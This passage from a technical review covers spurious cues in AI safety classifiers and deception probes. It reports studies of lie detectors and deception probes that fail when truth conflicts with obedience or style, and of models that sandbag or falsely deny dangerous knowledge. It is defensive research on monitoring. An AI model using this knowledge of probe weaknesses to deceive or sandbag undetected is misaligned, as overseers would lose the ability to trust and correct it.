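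The guarantee doesn't cover models with more features than examples, because many sets of weights can then produce equal margins. A probe on 4,096 activations would need more than 4,096 training examples to be covered. Fine-tuned guard models aren't covered, because they have billions of weights, far more than their training examples.

Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues introduced in 2021, encourages equal margins by penalising the squared output. In its simplest form the loss on one example is

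log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ f(x)²

Since f(x)² = m², this loss depends only on the margin and has its minimum at the same margin for every example. With λ = 0.1, that margin is about 1.18. In the two-feature example, the weights (1.18, 0) give every example this margin, so the solution ignores the cue. A model trained with the same logistic loss and an L2 penalty of the same strength on the weights gets the entire conflict group wrong.

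Holstege and colleagues show that, for a linear model on centred data, this form of spectral decoupling is equivalent to whitening followed by an L2 penalty, so it has the same weakness. When the core feature is noisy, no classifier can give every example the ideal margin. In the noisy two-feature example, the best unpenalised logistic predictor is right on 46% of the conflict group, and this falls towards 11% as λ grows. A strong output penalty can therefore remove the cue in one dataset and increase its relative influence in another.

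Puli and colleagues also tested three losses of their own, which they group with spectral decoupling under the name margin control:

- The log penalty adds λ log(1 + f(x)²), which grows more slowly than the squared penalty.
- The stitched loss is the ordinary logistic loss up to a threshold u. Beyond it, the loss for margin m is the logistic loss at 2u − m, so it rises again.
- The damped loss replaces m with m(1 − σ(m/T)), where σ is the logistic function and T is a constant. It is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T. (The paper gives 0.278T, which is the damped value at that margin.)

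The next table gives worst-group accuracy on two image datasets and CivilComments. The first figure in each pair is for settings chosen using group labels in the validation data, and the second is for settings chosen by class-balanced accuracy alone. Just Train Twice is an existing method that trains one model, then trains another with more weight on the examples the first got wrong.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
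|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% / 69.1% | 72.8% / 57.5% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% / 71.7% | 75.2% / 53.3% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% / 78.7% | 81.4% / 70.3% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| Log penalty | 78.2% / 77.9% | 82.8% / 74.2% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
| Stitched loss | 75.9% / 74.5% | 81.1% / 76.7% | 67.8% / 66.0% |
| Damped loss | 78.6% / 74.8% | 79.4% / 70.8% | 69.6% / 65.6% |

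The second figures are more relevant to an unknown cue because they were obtained without any group labels. All four margin losses beat ordinary training on all three datasets, while Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training on two. The improvement on CivilComments, from 60.7% to as much as 67.8%, is the best evidence here that such a penalty can help a toxicity filter. Idrissi and colleagues reached 72.0% on this dataset by reweighting groups, but they knew the groups and used a different training procedure. Each figure in the table is an average of only two training runs.

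Choosing settings without group labels lowered the margin losses' scores by at most four points on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but it lowered spectral decoupling's score on CelebA by 11 points. Puli and colleagues justify class-balanced selection by arguing that, when a core feature determines the label, only a model that relies mainly on that feature can reach the highest validation accuracy. Toxicity labels do not fit this assumption well because raters disagree about them, so the theory does not guarantee the gain on CivilComments.

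Puli and colleagues also suggest why strong weight penalties helped ordinary training in the search by Idrissi and colleagues. Combining a strong penalty with a high learning rate may make training unstable enough to stop margins from growing. They compared two combinations of these settings on CelebA, and worst-group accuracy was 20 points higher for the combination with the higher learning rate. The best model from that combination had a loss of about 0.4 both on examples where the cue and label agreed and on examples where they conflicted. These results support the explanation, but a comparison of two combinations cannot rule out other explanations.

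### Requiring evidence from several parts of a text

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* describes a streaming probe with a penalty designed for safety data. A streaming probe scores each token, and a common way to train one puts most of the weight on the highest-scoring passages, so a single alarming term can determine the classification. Earlier streaming probes made such mistakes even though their training data included many harmless conversations about biology. The paper therefore attributes part of the problem to how a probe combines its scores.

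The new probe first averages the token scores over every window of 16 consecutive tokens, which gives a score z̄ₜ for the window ending at token t. It then averages the eight highest window scores to get a score for the whole text. A high total therefore requires eight high windows. The second change is a penalty on uneven evidence:

V = Σₜ pₜ (z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σₜ pₜ

Here pₜ = σ(z̄ₜ/2) gives more weight to suspicious windows, and μ is the weighted average of the window scores. Training adds 0.01 × V to the loss on each harmless text. It adds nothing on harmful texts, because real evidence of harm may appear in a few separate places, such as an initial request and a later follow-up. In most of the comparisons, applying the penalty to all texts gave worse results than applying it only to harmless ones.

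The rule assumes that spurious evidence comes in isolated spikes. This fits a single technical term, but a cue such as a dataset's formatting or typical phrasing can raise the score of every window. The eight windows can also overlap. Each token belongs to 16 windows, so one token with an extreme score could raise all eight of the highest-scoring ones. The rule makes a verdict based on one token harder to reach but doesn't ensure that the evidence comes from separate parts of the text.

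On two biology test sets, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, average AUROC rose from 97.40% with the earlier probe to 98.21%. The share of harmful conversations caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 35.55% in relative terms. An improvement of that size would take a probe from catching 50% to catching about 68%.

The next table separates the two changes. It uses Cunningham and colleagues' variant of AUROC, which covers only low false-positive rates.

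| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier streaming probe | 65.35% | 60.87% | 70.53% |
| Earlier probe with the penalty | 68.99% | 63.20% | 72.81% |
| Average of the eight highest windows | 78.83% | 77.72% | 82.87% |
| Eight highest windows with the penalty | 82.15% | 80.47% | 84.62% |

Most of the improvement comes from changing how the probe combines its scores. With Llama-3.1-8B, this change adds 13.5 points and the penalty adds another 3.3. On chemistry, the penalty adds only 0.7 points with the same model, which is less than the variation between training runs.

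These tests measure overall detection and don't isolate the keyword cue. One of the biology sets takes its harmful examples from attempts to defeat safeguards and its harmless ones from ordinary chatbot traffic, so differences in style may help a probe separate them. The other takes both kinds from one collection of biology conversations. On that harder set, the new probe scored 68.29% with Llama-3.1-8B on the same measure, and the best competing probe scored 53.53%. With Gemma-2-9B, the new probe led by less than one point.

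A separate test of false alarms used harmless prompts full of alarming biological terms. A language model combined 64 terms with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues, translations and corrections of typing errors. A second model scored how suspicious each prompt looked, and the researchers kept the 448 it rated clearly innocent. All the probes did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests. The new probe beat the earlier one by 1.53 AUROC points with Llama-3.1-8B and 2.66 with Qwen3-8B, and ranked second with both models. A fine-tuned guard model also lost accuracy.

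The gain on the cue that motivated the method is therefore small. The figures also measure AUROC rather than false-alarm rates. Most probes, including the new one, still flagged harmless discussions of a computer game in which players spread a virus. The paper also reports problems with long professional conversations, where technical terms appear throughout and the evidence looks consistent.

The method did best on long texts. Conversations about biological and chemical weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens, while those in a more general high-stakes test averaged about 300. On the general test, the new probe led the earlier one by only 0.3 to 1.1 points and trailed the best alternatives. The vaguer definition of "high-stakes" may also have contributed to the weaker result.

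The paper reports test-set results for different numbers of windows and penalty strengths. Eight windows worked better than four or 16. To choose these settings without looking at the test data, a developer would need a validation set. If the harmless prompts in that set contained no alarming terms, the developer would have no reason to prefer a setting that reduces false alarms caused by keywords. Adding harmless prompts like the 448 would fix this, but someone would first have to suspect that the classifier was relying on keywords.

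### Learning a small correction from the model's errors

Another approach limits how much of a classifier can change. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, first train a network normally on 80% of the training data. They then use the remaining 20% to find the examples that the network handles badly. If pᵢ is the probability that it gives to the correct label of example i, the example's weight is

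μᵢ = exp(γ(1 − pᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(γ(1 − pⱼ))

A confident error therefore counts more than a confident correct answer. Suppose the conflict group makes up 1% of the examples, and the network is almost certain of the wrong answer on every example in that group and of the right answer on the rest. The group then receives about 7% of the total weight with γ = 2, and about 60% with γ = 5. This gives much of the effect of reweighting groups without anyone having to mark the cue.

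The method next computes the covariance of the network's final-layer features with these weights and keeps its k leading eigenvectors, the columns of a matrix V. The corrected output is

f_new(x) = f(x) + Aᵀ Vᵀ e(x)

where e(x) is the feature vector and f(x) the original output. Training fits only the small matrix A. The limit on k is a form of regularisation, since it confines the correction to k directions. It rests on the assumption that the network's errors cluster in those directions.

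Gourabathina and colleagues compared the method with up to 24 others on seven datasets. With no group labels in training or validation, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on five datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best method on the other two. On intensive-care records, it improved on ordinary training by 6.1 points. On a registry of heart patients, where ordinary training already reached 93.3%, it gained 0.9 points. CivilComments was the only dataset related to safety classifiers.

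The weighting could cause problems for safety data when labels are wrong. If a rater marks a harmless comment as toxic and the network correctly classifies it as harmless, pᵢ is low and the mistaken label gets extra weight. This could matter for datasets such as the tweet collections that Sap and colleagues studied.

The team used accuracy on the worst class to set γ and k without group labels, after limiting k to values that covered 50% to 90% of the weighted variance. Worst-class accuracy can identify a classifier that neglects one label, but it can miss a cue that harms both classes equally. In the noisy two-feature example, the classifier that uses the cue has the higher accuracy in each class, so this criterion would also select it.

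The same paper gives a reason to look for such methods even when developers know some of the cues. Group DRO controls the loss only for groups on its list. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any population with at least two groups has at least one group whose omission from the list leads to one of two unwelcome results. Either ordinary training is already optimal for the shortened list, or some solution that is optimal for that list does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. The theorem doesn't imply that every omission does harm.

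### Choosing directions for a deception probe

Another way to limit a probe is to choose which directions it may use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this with probes for deception by a language model. They trained the probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations in role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. Two concern insider trading, where the model either reports its trade to a manager or answers a follow-up question about it. The third concerns sandbagging.

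The score of a restricted probe is

s(x) = b + Σ_{j∈S} vⱼ (uⱼ·x)

where uⱼ is a principal direction of the role-playing data, S is the chosen set of directions and b is a constant. An ordinary L2-penalised probe on all the activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on the insider-trading reports, 0.874 on the follow-up answers and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on each target dataset, using only the first 100 principal directions of the role-playing data, scored between 0.869 and 0.950. The activations therefore contained useful information that the role-playing probe had failed to use.

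To test whether choosing better directions could solve this, Yoo and Skapars added directions one at a time. At each step they kept the direction that most improved AUROC on labelled target data, but they always fitted the probe's weights on role-playing data. Between 8 and 15 directions were enough to reach 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. These scores are an upper bound on what selection can achieve, because they relied on labelled target data that a developer facing this problem would not have.

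Simple rules did not find these directions. Choosing directions by their weight in the role-playing probe gave about the same transfer as using all the activations. Choosing those with the largest variance did much worse on the reports and on sandbagging. Variance did not predict which directions would transfer, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the assumption behind whitening to deception probes.

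In the last method, a language model judged each of the 100 directions. It read the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how the two groups differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely that difference was to hold elsewhere. No direction scored above 6. The researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

| Directions used | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
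|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 directions chosen by the judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Directions chosen with labelled target data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The judge's choice closed 78% of the gap on the reports but only 25% on sandbagging, where the probe remained weak. The ordinary probe already did well on the follow-up answers, so the comparison there is not very informative.

This method deals most directly with the problem of validation data that share the cue, because it doesn't use validation accuracy to choose its directions. It relies on the judge's opinion of what is peculiar to role-playing. Nobody has to name a cue beforehand, but the method will keep any cue that the judge mistakes for deception. The experiment also used one model and one training dataset, and the researchers chose the layer because an earlier analysis had found that it transferred best between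 domains. That choice may make the results better than a developer could expect without data from other domains.

### Generative classifiers

The methods so far keep the usual type of classifier, which learns the probability of a label given a text, p(y | x). A generative classifier learns what the texts with each label look like, p(x | y), and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ_y′ p(x | y′) p(y′)

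A generative classifier for text could consist of one language model trained on harmful prompts and another trained on harmless ones, with a new prompt classified by comparing the probabilities the two models give it. A guard such as Llama Guard generates its verdict as text, but it is not a generative classifier in this sense because it learns to predict the label from the conversation.

The argument for this approach is that modelling the whole text rewards learning the core feature even when the cue alone would separate most examples. An ordinary classifier can ignore any feature it doesn't need to fit the labels. A generative classifier also doesn't favour features with large values. In the two-feature example, the cue matches the label with probability 0.9 whether its scale is 5 or 500. If the core feature determines the label, an ideal generative classifier gets the conflict group right.

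It does not escape the problem of a noisy core feature. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds

log [p(harmful | x) / p(harmless | x)] = 2x_c + a ln 9

where a is +1 or −1 according to the cue. This is the same predictor that unpenalised logistic regression finds with unlimited data, and it is right on 46% of the conflict group.

A poor model of the text can make this worse. Suppose a dataset's formatting leaves three marks that always occur together. Naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier, treats them as independent and counts the cue three times, so the cue's term becomes 3a ln 9. Accuracy on the conflict group then falls to about 1%.

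A generative classifier doesn't need a penalty to balance the cue against the core feature, but developers still have to choose the model's size and how long to train it. If they choose by accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data, they may pick a model that captures formatting well but meaning badly.

### Training data without conflict examples

All of these methods have difficulty if the training data contain no conflict examples, as with harmful refusals in WildGuardMix. Suppose the cue in the two-feature example always agrees with the label. Then x_s always equals 5x_c, and the data vary along a single direction. Whitening can rescale that direction but can't separate the two features, so the cue still supplies 25/26 of the score. An output penalty gives the same result when training starts from zero, because every step moves the two weights in the ratio 1 to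 5. A correction based on errors has no conflict errors to learn from.

An ideal generative classifier would give a conflict example a probability of zero under both labels, and Bayes' rule would then produce no classification. A real model would give it some small probability, and its classification would depend on how it extrapolates. A developer could at least use the low probability as a sign that the input is unlike the training data.

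## If the cue is known, is it better to penalise it or to change the training data?

Changing the training data has worked better when a developer knows the cue and can obtain examples that contradict it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that most earlier lie detectors rated a false answer that followed an instruction as more honest than a true answer that broke it. Adding one kind of question to the training data solved this problem in the paper's tests. Penalising a known cue can also work, sometimes with fewer labelled examples, but the developer has to tune the penalty's strength, and it can suppress real evidence of harm along with the cue.

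### Penalising a change in the score when only the cue changes

Counterfactual pairing compares each training text x with an edited copy x′ in which only the cue differs. If the cue is an identity term, the copy of "Some people are gay" could be "Some people are straight". One form of the training loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (μ/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′))²

The first term is the ordinary average loss. The second term grows when the edit changes the score, and μ sets its weight. Garg and colleagues applied this kind of penalty to toxicity classifiers in 2019. The scores became more consistent across identity terms, and overall performance did not drop.

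The two-feature example shows how this differs from an L2 penalty. Take the version in which the core feature has noise of variance 1, and let the edited copy reverse the cue from 5 to −5 or back. The score changes by 10w_s, so the penalty is 100μw_s² and leaves the core weight alone. With squared loss, the solution is

w_c = (9 + 100μ) / (34 + 200μ)  and  w_s = 4 / (34 + 200μ)

| μ | Average accuracy, same source | Conflict-group accuracy |
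|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 48% |
| 1 | 87% | 79% |
| 10 | 85% | 84% |

As μ grows, accuracy on the conflict group rises to 84%, the most the core feature allows. Whitening and output penalties could not achieve this. But average accuracy on data from the same source as the training data peaks near μ = 0.1, where the classifier still gets half the conflict group wrong. A developer who tunes μ on a random held-out sample will therefore choose too weak a penalty. Accuracy on conflict examples is a better guide for choosing μ.

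The developer can also train on the edited copies. If each copy keeps the label of its original, the cue agrees with the label in exactly half of the examples. The solution is then w_c = 1/2 and w_s = 0, the same as with a very large μ, but there is no penalty strength to tune. As with reweighting, adding an L2 penalty does no harm.

Both uses assume that the edit leaves the correct label unchanged. This is false when the cue contributes to the meaning. "How do I kill my neighbour?" becomes harmless if "greet" replaces "kill", but a pairing penalty still pushes the two questions towards the same score. "That's so gay", used as an insult, is no longer insulting if "straight" replaces "gay". When the copies are training data, the developer can correct the edited copy's label and keep the pair, which helps the classifier learn when the word matters. With a pairing penalty, the simplest remedy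 is to leave the pair out.

### Penalising listed words

An attribution is an estimate of how much one word contributed to a score, such as the change in the score when a mask replaces the word. An attribution penalty adds the following term to the loss:

α Σᵢ Σ_{w∈S} φ(w, xᵢ)²

Here S is a list of words, φ(w, xᵢ) is the attribution of word w in text i, and α sets the penalty's strength. In 2020, Kennedy and colleagues used such a penalty on hate-speech classifiers, with a list of identity terms. It limited false alarms on text from other sources without reducing performance on the original source. The developer only has to write the list and needs no edited copies or cue labels.

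For a linear classifier that counts words, a word's attribution is its weight, so the method amounts to an L2 penalty on the listed words alone. The penalty can fail if the list misses part of the cue. If a dataset's formatting leaves two marks that always occur together and the list includes only one, training can move all the weight to the other without raising the loss. In the noisy example, accuracy on the conflict group then stays at 11% however large α is. Counterfactual pairing has the same problem if the edit changes only one of the marks.

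The penalty can also suppress useful evidence. Suppose the cue agrees with the label 70% of the time in use, as words for weapons might. In the noisy example, a classifier that ignores the cue is 84% accurate on this traffic, and the best classifier that uses it is 86% accurate. Real language makes the problem harder because a word's relevance depends on its context. "Kill" should add almost nothing to the score of a question about a frozen program and a lot to the score of a question about a neighbour, but the penalty pushes both contributions towards zero.

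### Removing the cue from the representation

Other penalties act on the representation h, the vector that a network computes before its final layer. In adversarial training, a second classifier with weights ψ learns to predict the cue from h. Training adjusts the main network's weights θ to keep the label loss low and the second classifier's loss high:

minimise over θ, maximise over ψ: L_label(θ) − λ L_cue(θ, ψ)

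This penalty requires cue labels for the training examples, and it works poorly when the cue follows the label closely. In the noiseless two-feature example, harm predicts the cue with 90% accuracy, so the adversary's accuracy can fall to chance only if h also loses the information about harm. Training a separate adversary on each label's examples avoids this problem, because harm doesn't vary within a label.

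An embedding penalty needs no second classifier. One version penalises the distance between average representations:

λ Σ_y ‖m(y, cue) − m(y, no cue)‖²

Here m is the average of h over examples with label y, either with or without the cue. This version also needs both kinds of label. The cue may remain in h even when the averages are equal, because the two sets of vectors may still differ in other ways, such as their spread.

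Delzer and Bender tested two methods that start by estimating the cue's direction in the activations:

v = cov(h, q) / var(q)

where q is 1 if an example contains the cue and 0 otherwise. The estimate uses examples with only one label, for the same reason as the separate adversaries. In the two-feature example, the whole dataset would give a direction proportional to (0.8, 5), which includes some of the core feature. The harmful examples alone give a direction that contains only the cue.

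One of the two methods, P-ClArC, moves every example to the same position along v, so later layers cannot use that direction. It also destroys any core information that lies along v. The other, RR-ClArC, leaves the activations in place and adds a penalty to the loss:

λ (∇_h f · v)²

The term in brackets measures how much the score changes when h moves slightly in the cue's direction. For a linear probe, the penalty is λ(w·v)². It has the same effect as counterfactual pairing if the edit moves the activations along v.

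To estimate v, a developer needs examples with and without the cue that share a label. WildGuardMix has such examples for refusals, since its harmless responses include both refusals and other answers. A developer could therefore try a direction penalty on WildGuardMix, where group DRO cannot help. The estimate of v would be misleading if harmless refusals differed from other harmless answers in another relevant way.

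### Scarce data and a strong cue

Delzer and Bender compared these methods with one that creates new training examples. They used nine image datasets. Eight had 800 training images each, with only eight for each rare combination of label and cue. The ninth had about 1,500 microscope images of ovarian follicles, where a follicle's size correlates with its stage of growth but is not a valid criterion for it.

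The method that changes the training data is counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). A generative model alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction. A teacher, either a human expert or an accurate model, then decides whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, the network must have responded to an irrelevant change, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. Over many images, this adds examples to the groups that the network misclassifies.

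The next table averages the results over the nine datasets. The methods that need group labels had the true ones.

| Method | Average accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Retraining the last layer | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Removing the cue's direction (P-ClArC) | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Penalising the cue's direction (RR-ClArC) | 78.9% | 60.5% |
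| Adding counterfactual images (CFKD) | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Training on the new images beat the penalty by five points on accuracy averaged over groups, but by only three on worst-group accuracy. Each method had the higher worst-group accuracy on four of the nine datasets, and they tied on the other. On one dataset, of tissue images from two hospitals, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

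The comparison was not quite equal. CFKD's teacher was a model that had learned from balanced data. A developer with only biased data wouldn't have such a model and would need a human expert to supply the same judgement. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it had only 32 images on most datasets. Bender was also lead author on the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, so a test by another group would be useful.

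The penalty depended on accurate cue labels. When Delzer and Bender replaced the true labels with ones from an automated method, the penalty's average group accuracy on the follicle images fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. CFKD needs no cue labels, so its accuracy stayed at 83.9%.

CFKD took the most computation because it required training an image generator and producing four altered versions of every image. The penalty required a long search over layers, strengths and ways of estimating the direction.

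A text version of CFKD could use a language model to rewrite a prompt or response until a guard model's verdict changes, and a person could then decide whether the correct label had changed too. This might fill the empty group of harmful refusals in WildGuardMix. Delzer and Bender cite earlier image experiments in which CFKD worked even without conflict examples. Their own results are for small image networks, so it is unknown how much a guard model would benefit.

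### Lie detectors that respond to instructions

The best evidence from safety classifiers comes from probes for lying. von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception, plus their own adaptation of one of them to chat. All are linear and differ mainly in their training data.

The team put 1,486 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered each question once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 answers, which a language model and the paper's first author checked.

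Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, even if the answer suits the character the model is playing. The definition is debatable, since a model playing a flat-earther may not be deceiving anyone. They chose this definition because the user receives the same false information either way.

In the original answers, the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) predicts the label perfectly. False answers always follow a prompt that sets up a character, and true ones follow the ordinary assistant's prompt. The team removed this cue by placing both answers after the character's prompt. The true answer is then out of character and goes against the instructions, and the model gives it a lower probability.

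Three further tests set truth against one suspected cue at a time:

- **Likelihood.** The conversation contains a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After many rounds, the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character called Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
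- **Instruction compliance.** The system prompt demands a number in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13), which breaks the rule, and the false answer as [11], which follows it. Other examples demand round brackets instead.

The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive class.

| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Both answers after character's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
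|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Similar data, different fitting method | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
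| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes and no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes and no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: statements plus questions that demand a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

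On the compliance test, eight of the nine earlier versions scored between 0.03 and 0.39. A score of 0.03 means the probe ranked the false but obedient answer higher in 97% of pairs. The other version scored 0.956, but it ranked answers backwards on the original prompts and on the persona-belief test.

A score near zero shows that obedience, or something that accompanies it in this test, outweighs truth in the probe when the two conflict, just as the cue outweighed the core feature in the two-feature example. The probe may still have learned something about truth.

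The training data could explain this. In the chat version of the plain statements, the user asks for a fact, so every false statement also disobeys the user. Another probe was trained on true statements that came after instructions to be honest or dishonest. Its examples labelled dishonest were therefore true statements that went against the prompt, although the probe did not see the last few tokens of each. A large dataset did not prevent the problem, since the probe with the most training data, 129,776 responses, had the lowest compliance score on Llama.

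### Training data in which truth and obedience conflict

The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression, like several of the earlier ones. Von Klinski and colleagues trained it on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, in both affirmative and negated forms. They added yes-or-no questions with a system prompt that instructs the model to give the wrong answer. For example, the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, but the system prompt instructs the model always to answer "No". They inserted "Yes" and "No" in turn as the answer and labelled each as true or false.

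On these questions, the wrong answer received more than 99% of the probability that the models gave to the two answers. Truth therefore conflicts with both obedience and likelihood. These questions make up a third of the training data by weight. In the rest, the user asks for a true statement, so truth and obedience still tend to go together. But a probe that relied on obedience alone would now misclassify a third of its training data, whereas before it could have fitted all of it.

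The new probe scored at least 0.976 in every column, but only part of the improvement came from the added questions. Reading the activations at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the statement's last token, raised the plain-statement probe's AUROC after the character's prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. It raised the probe's compliance score only from 0.070 to 0.164. The added questions then raised the chat version's compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and its score after the character's prompt from 0.885 to 0.976.

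The perfect compliance score is unsurprising because the team designed the training data to break that correlation. The results with characters are better evidence that the fix generalises, since the training data contained no characters.

The earlier probes might have failed simply because the inserted answers were not written by the model under the given prompt. To check this, the team placed both answers after the ordinary assistant's prompt, where the true answer is again the likely and obedient one. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 there, compared with 0.328 after the character's prompt, so insertion alone does not explain its failure.

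After the character's prompt, the new probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. Its weakest result was 0.693, for a wizard from the Harry Potter books on Gemma 3. The older probe, trained on truthful and dishonest replies, did slightly better on Gemma 3, with 0.934. Its compliance score was 0.032 on Llama, 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4. The same training data can therefore make a probe rely on a cue in one model and not in another, so a developer has to repeat the tests for each model.

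Some earlier probes beat the new one on Gemma when every answer followed its original prompt. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 in this setting and the new probe scored 0.964. The "Did you lie?" probe also passed all three cue tests, scoring 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990. But its AUROC was 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Something other than likelihood, persona belief or compliance, at least as the tests measured them, must have reversed its ranking. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounding factors probably remain.

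### Training on varied styles

Style is a simpler cue to vary. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tests how well probes for instructed falsehoods still work on Gemma 3 models when the system prompt also sets a style, such as talking like a pirate. On the 27-billion-parameter model, AUROC fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485 across eight styles.

The paper then trained new probes on the original data plus answers in pirate, formal, robotic and poetic styles. It tested them on Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic answers. Average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model and 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter version.

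The rise from 0.485 to 0.983 overstates the effect of the added styles, because the second experiment on the larger model also used a different layer. At that layer, a probe trained without the added styles already scored 0.921. The corresponding probe on the smaller model scored 0.916. In a like-for-like comparison, the added styles therefore raised the score by about 0.06. They may also have helped indirectly, since the new layer was chosen during training that included them. Sarcasm remained the hardest style, at 0.932 on the larger model and 0.937 on the smaller one.

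The paper also contains evidence of a cue that training on varied styles may not remove. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because the model answered correctly despite instructions to lie. The standard probes detected these answers as well as real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. They seem to respond to the instruction to deceive, whether or not the answer is false. This could be useful for detecting bad instructions, but it is not the same as detecting lies. The augmented probes could have kept this cue, because the styled data contained the same kind of instructions.

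### Different kinds of deception

Even a probe that doesn't rely on the known cues may miss some kinds of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to tell whether a factual statement followed an honest or a dishonest instruction. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. More facts of the same kind would therefore have made little difference, while different instructions could change performance considerably.

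The team next wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure. Averaged over ten test datasets, the results were:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and dishonest instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single alternative, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each specialised probe by its test result. They also generated artificial test sets for all 16 kinds of deception, where the matching probe was known in advance. That probe beat the standard one for 12 kinds but was among the best three for only eight. The probes overlap considerably, and matching one to the expected kind of deception only sometimes helps.

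One of Natarajan and colleagues' examples resembles the compliance problem. A system prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer about faulty software as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies correctly did not flag it. They suggest that the standard probe may classify honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

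*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found an even wider spread on Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion weights. A logistic-regression probe at about two thirds of the model's depth scored 0.84 on lies the model was instructed to tell about itself, but only 0.13 when the model falsely denied having dangerous knowledge. A more flexible probe, which could also use products of activations, scored 0.67 and 0.12. Probes trained within each dataset, on activations from a follow-up question, reached 1.00 and 0.95. The activations therefore contained a usable signal in both cases, but a more flexible classifier did not extract it when the training data was unsuitable.

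### Labels, cost and side effects

The two routes require different kinds of work from the developer:

| Method | What the developer must supply | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairing | Edited copies whose correct label is unchanged | Equal scores for texts that differ in meaning |
| Attribution penalty | A list of words | Less weight on a word where it matters |
| Adversarial or embedding penalty | Cue labels as well as harm labels | Loss of information about harm |
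| Generated conflict examples | An editing method and a reliable judge of the results | Mistaken labels in the training data |
| Training data designed to separate cue and label | Examples or templates with known labels | New regularities that a classifier can exploit |

A penalty makes most sense when the cue is easy to describe but conflict examples are hard to find. An attribution penalty on identity terms, for example, requires no new training texts. The developer still has to collect conflict examples to choose the penalty's strength and check the result. Some of those examples could also go into the training data, but the developer has to keep them separate from the ones used for checking.

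New data can be easy to produce when a simple rule determines the correct label. The questions about chemical symbols need only a template and a table of elements. Requests for dangerous information take more work, because an expert may have to judge whether an edited version is still harmful. Fine-tuning a guard again also takes much more compute than refitting a probe, which only requires running the language model once on each new text.

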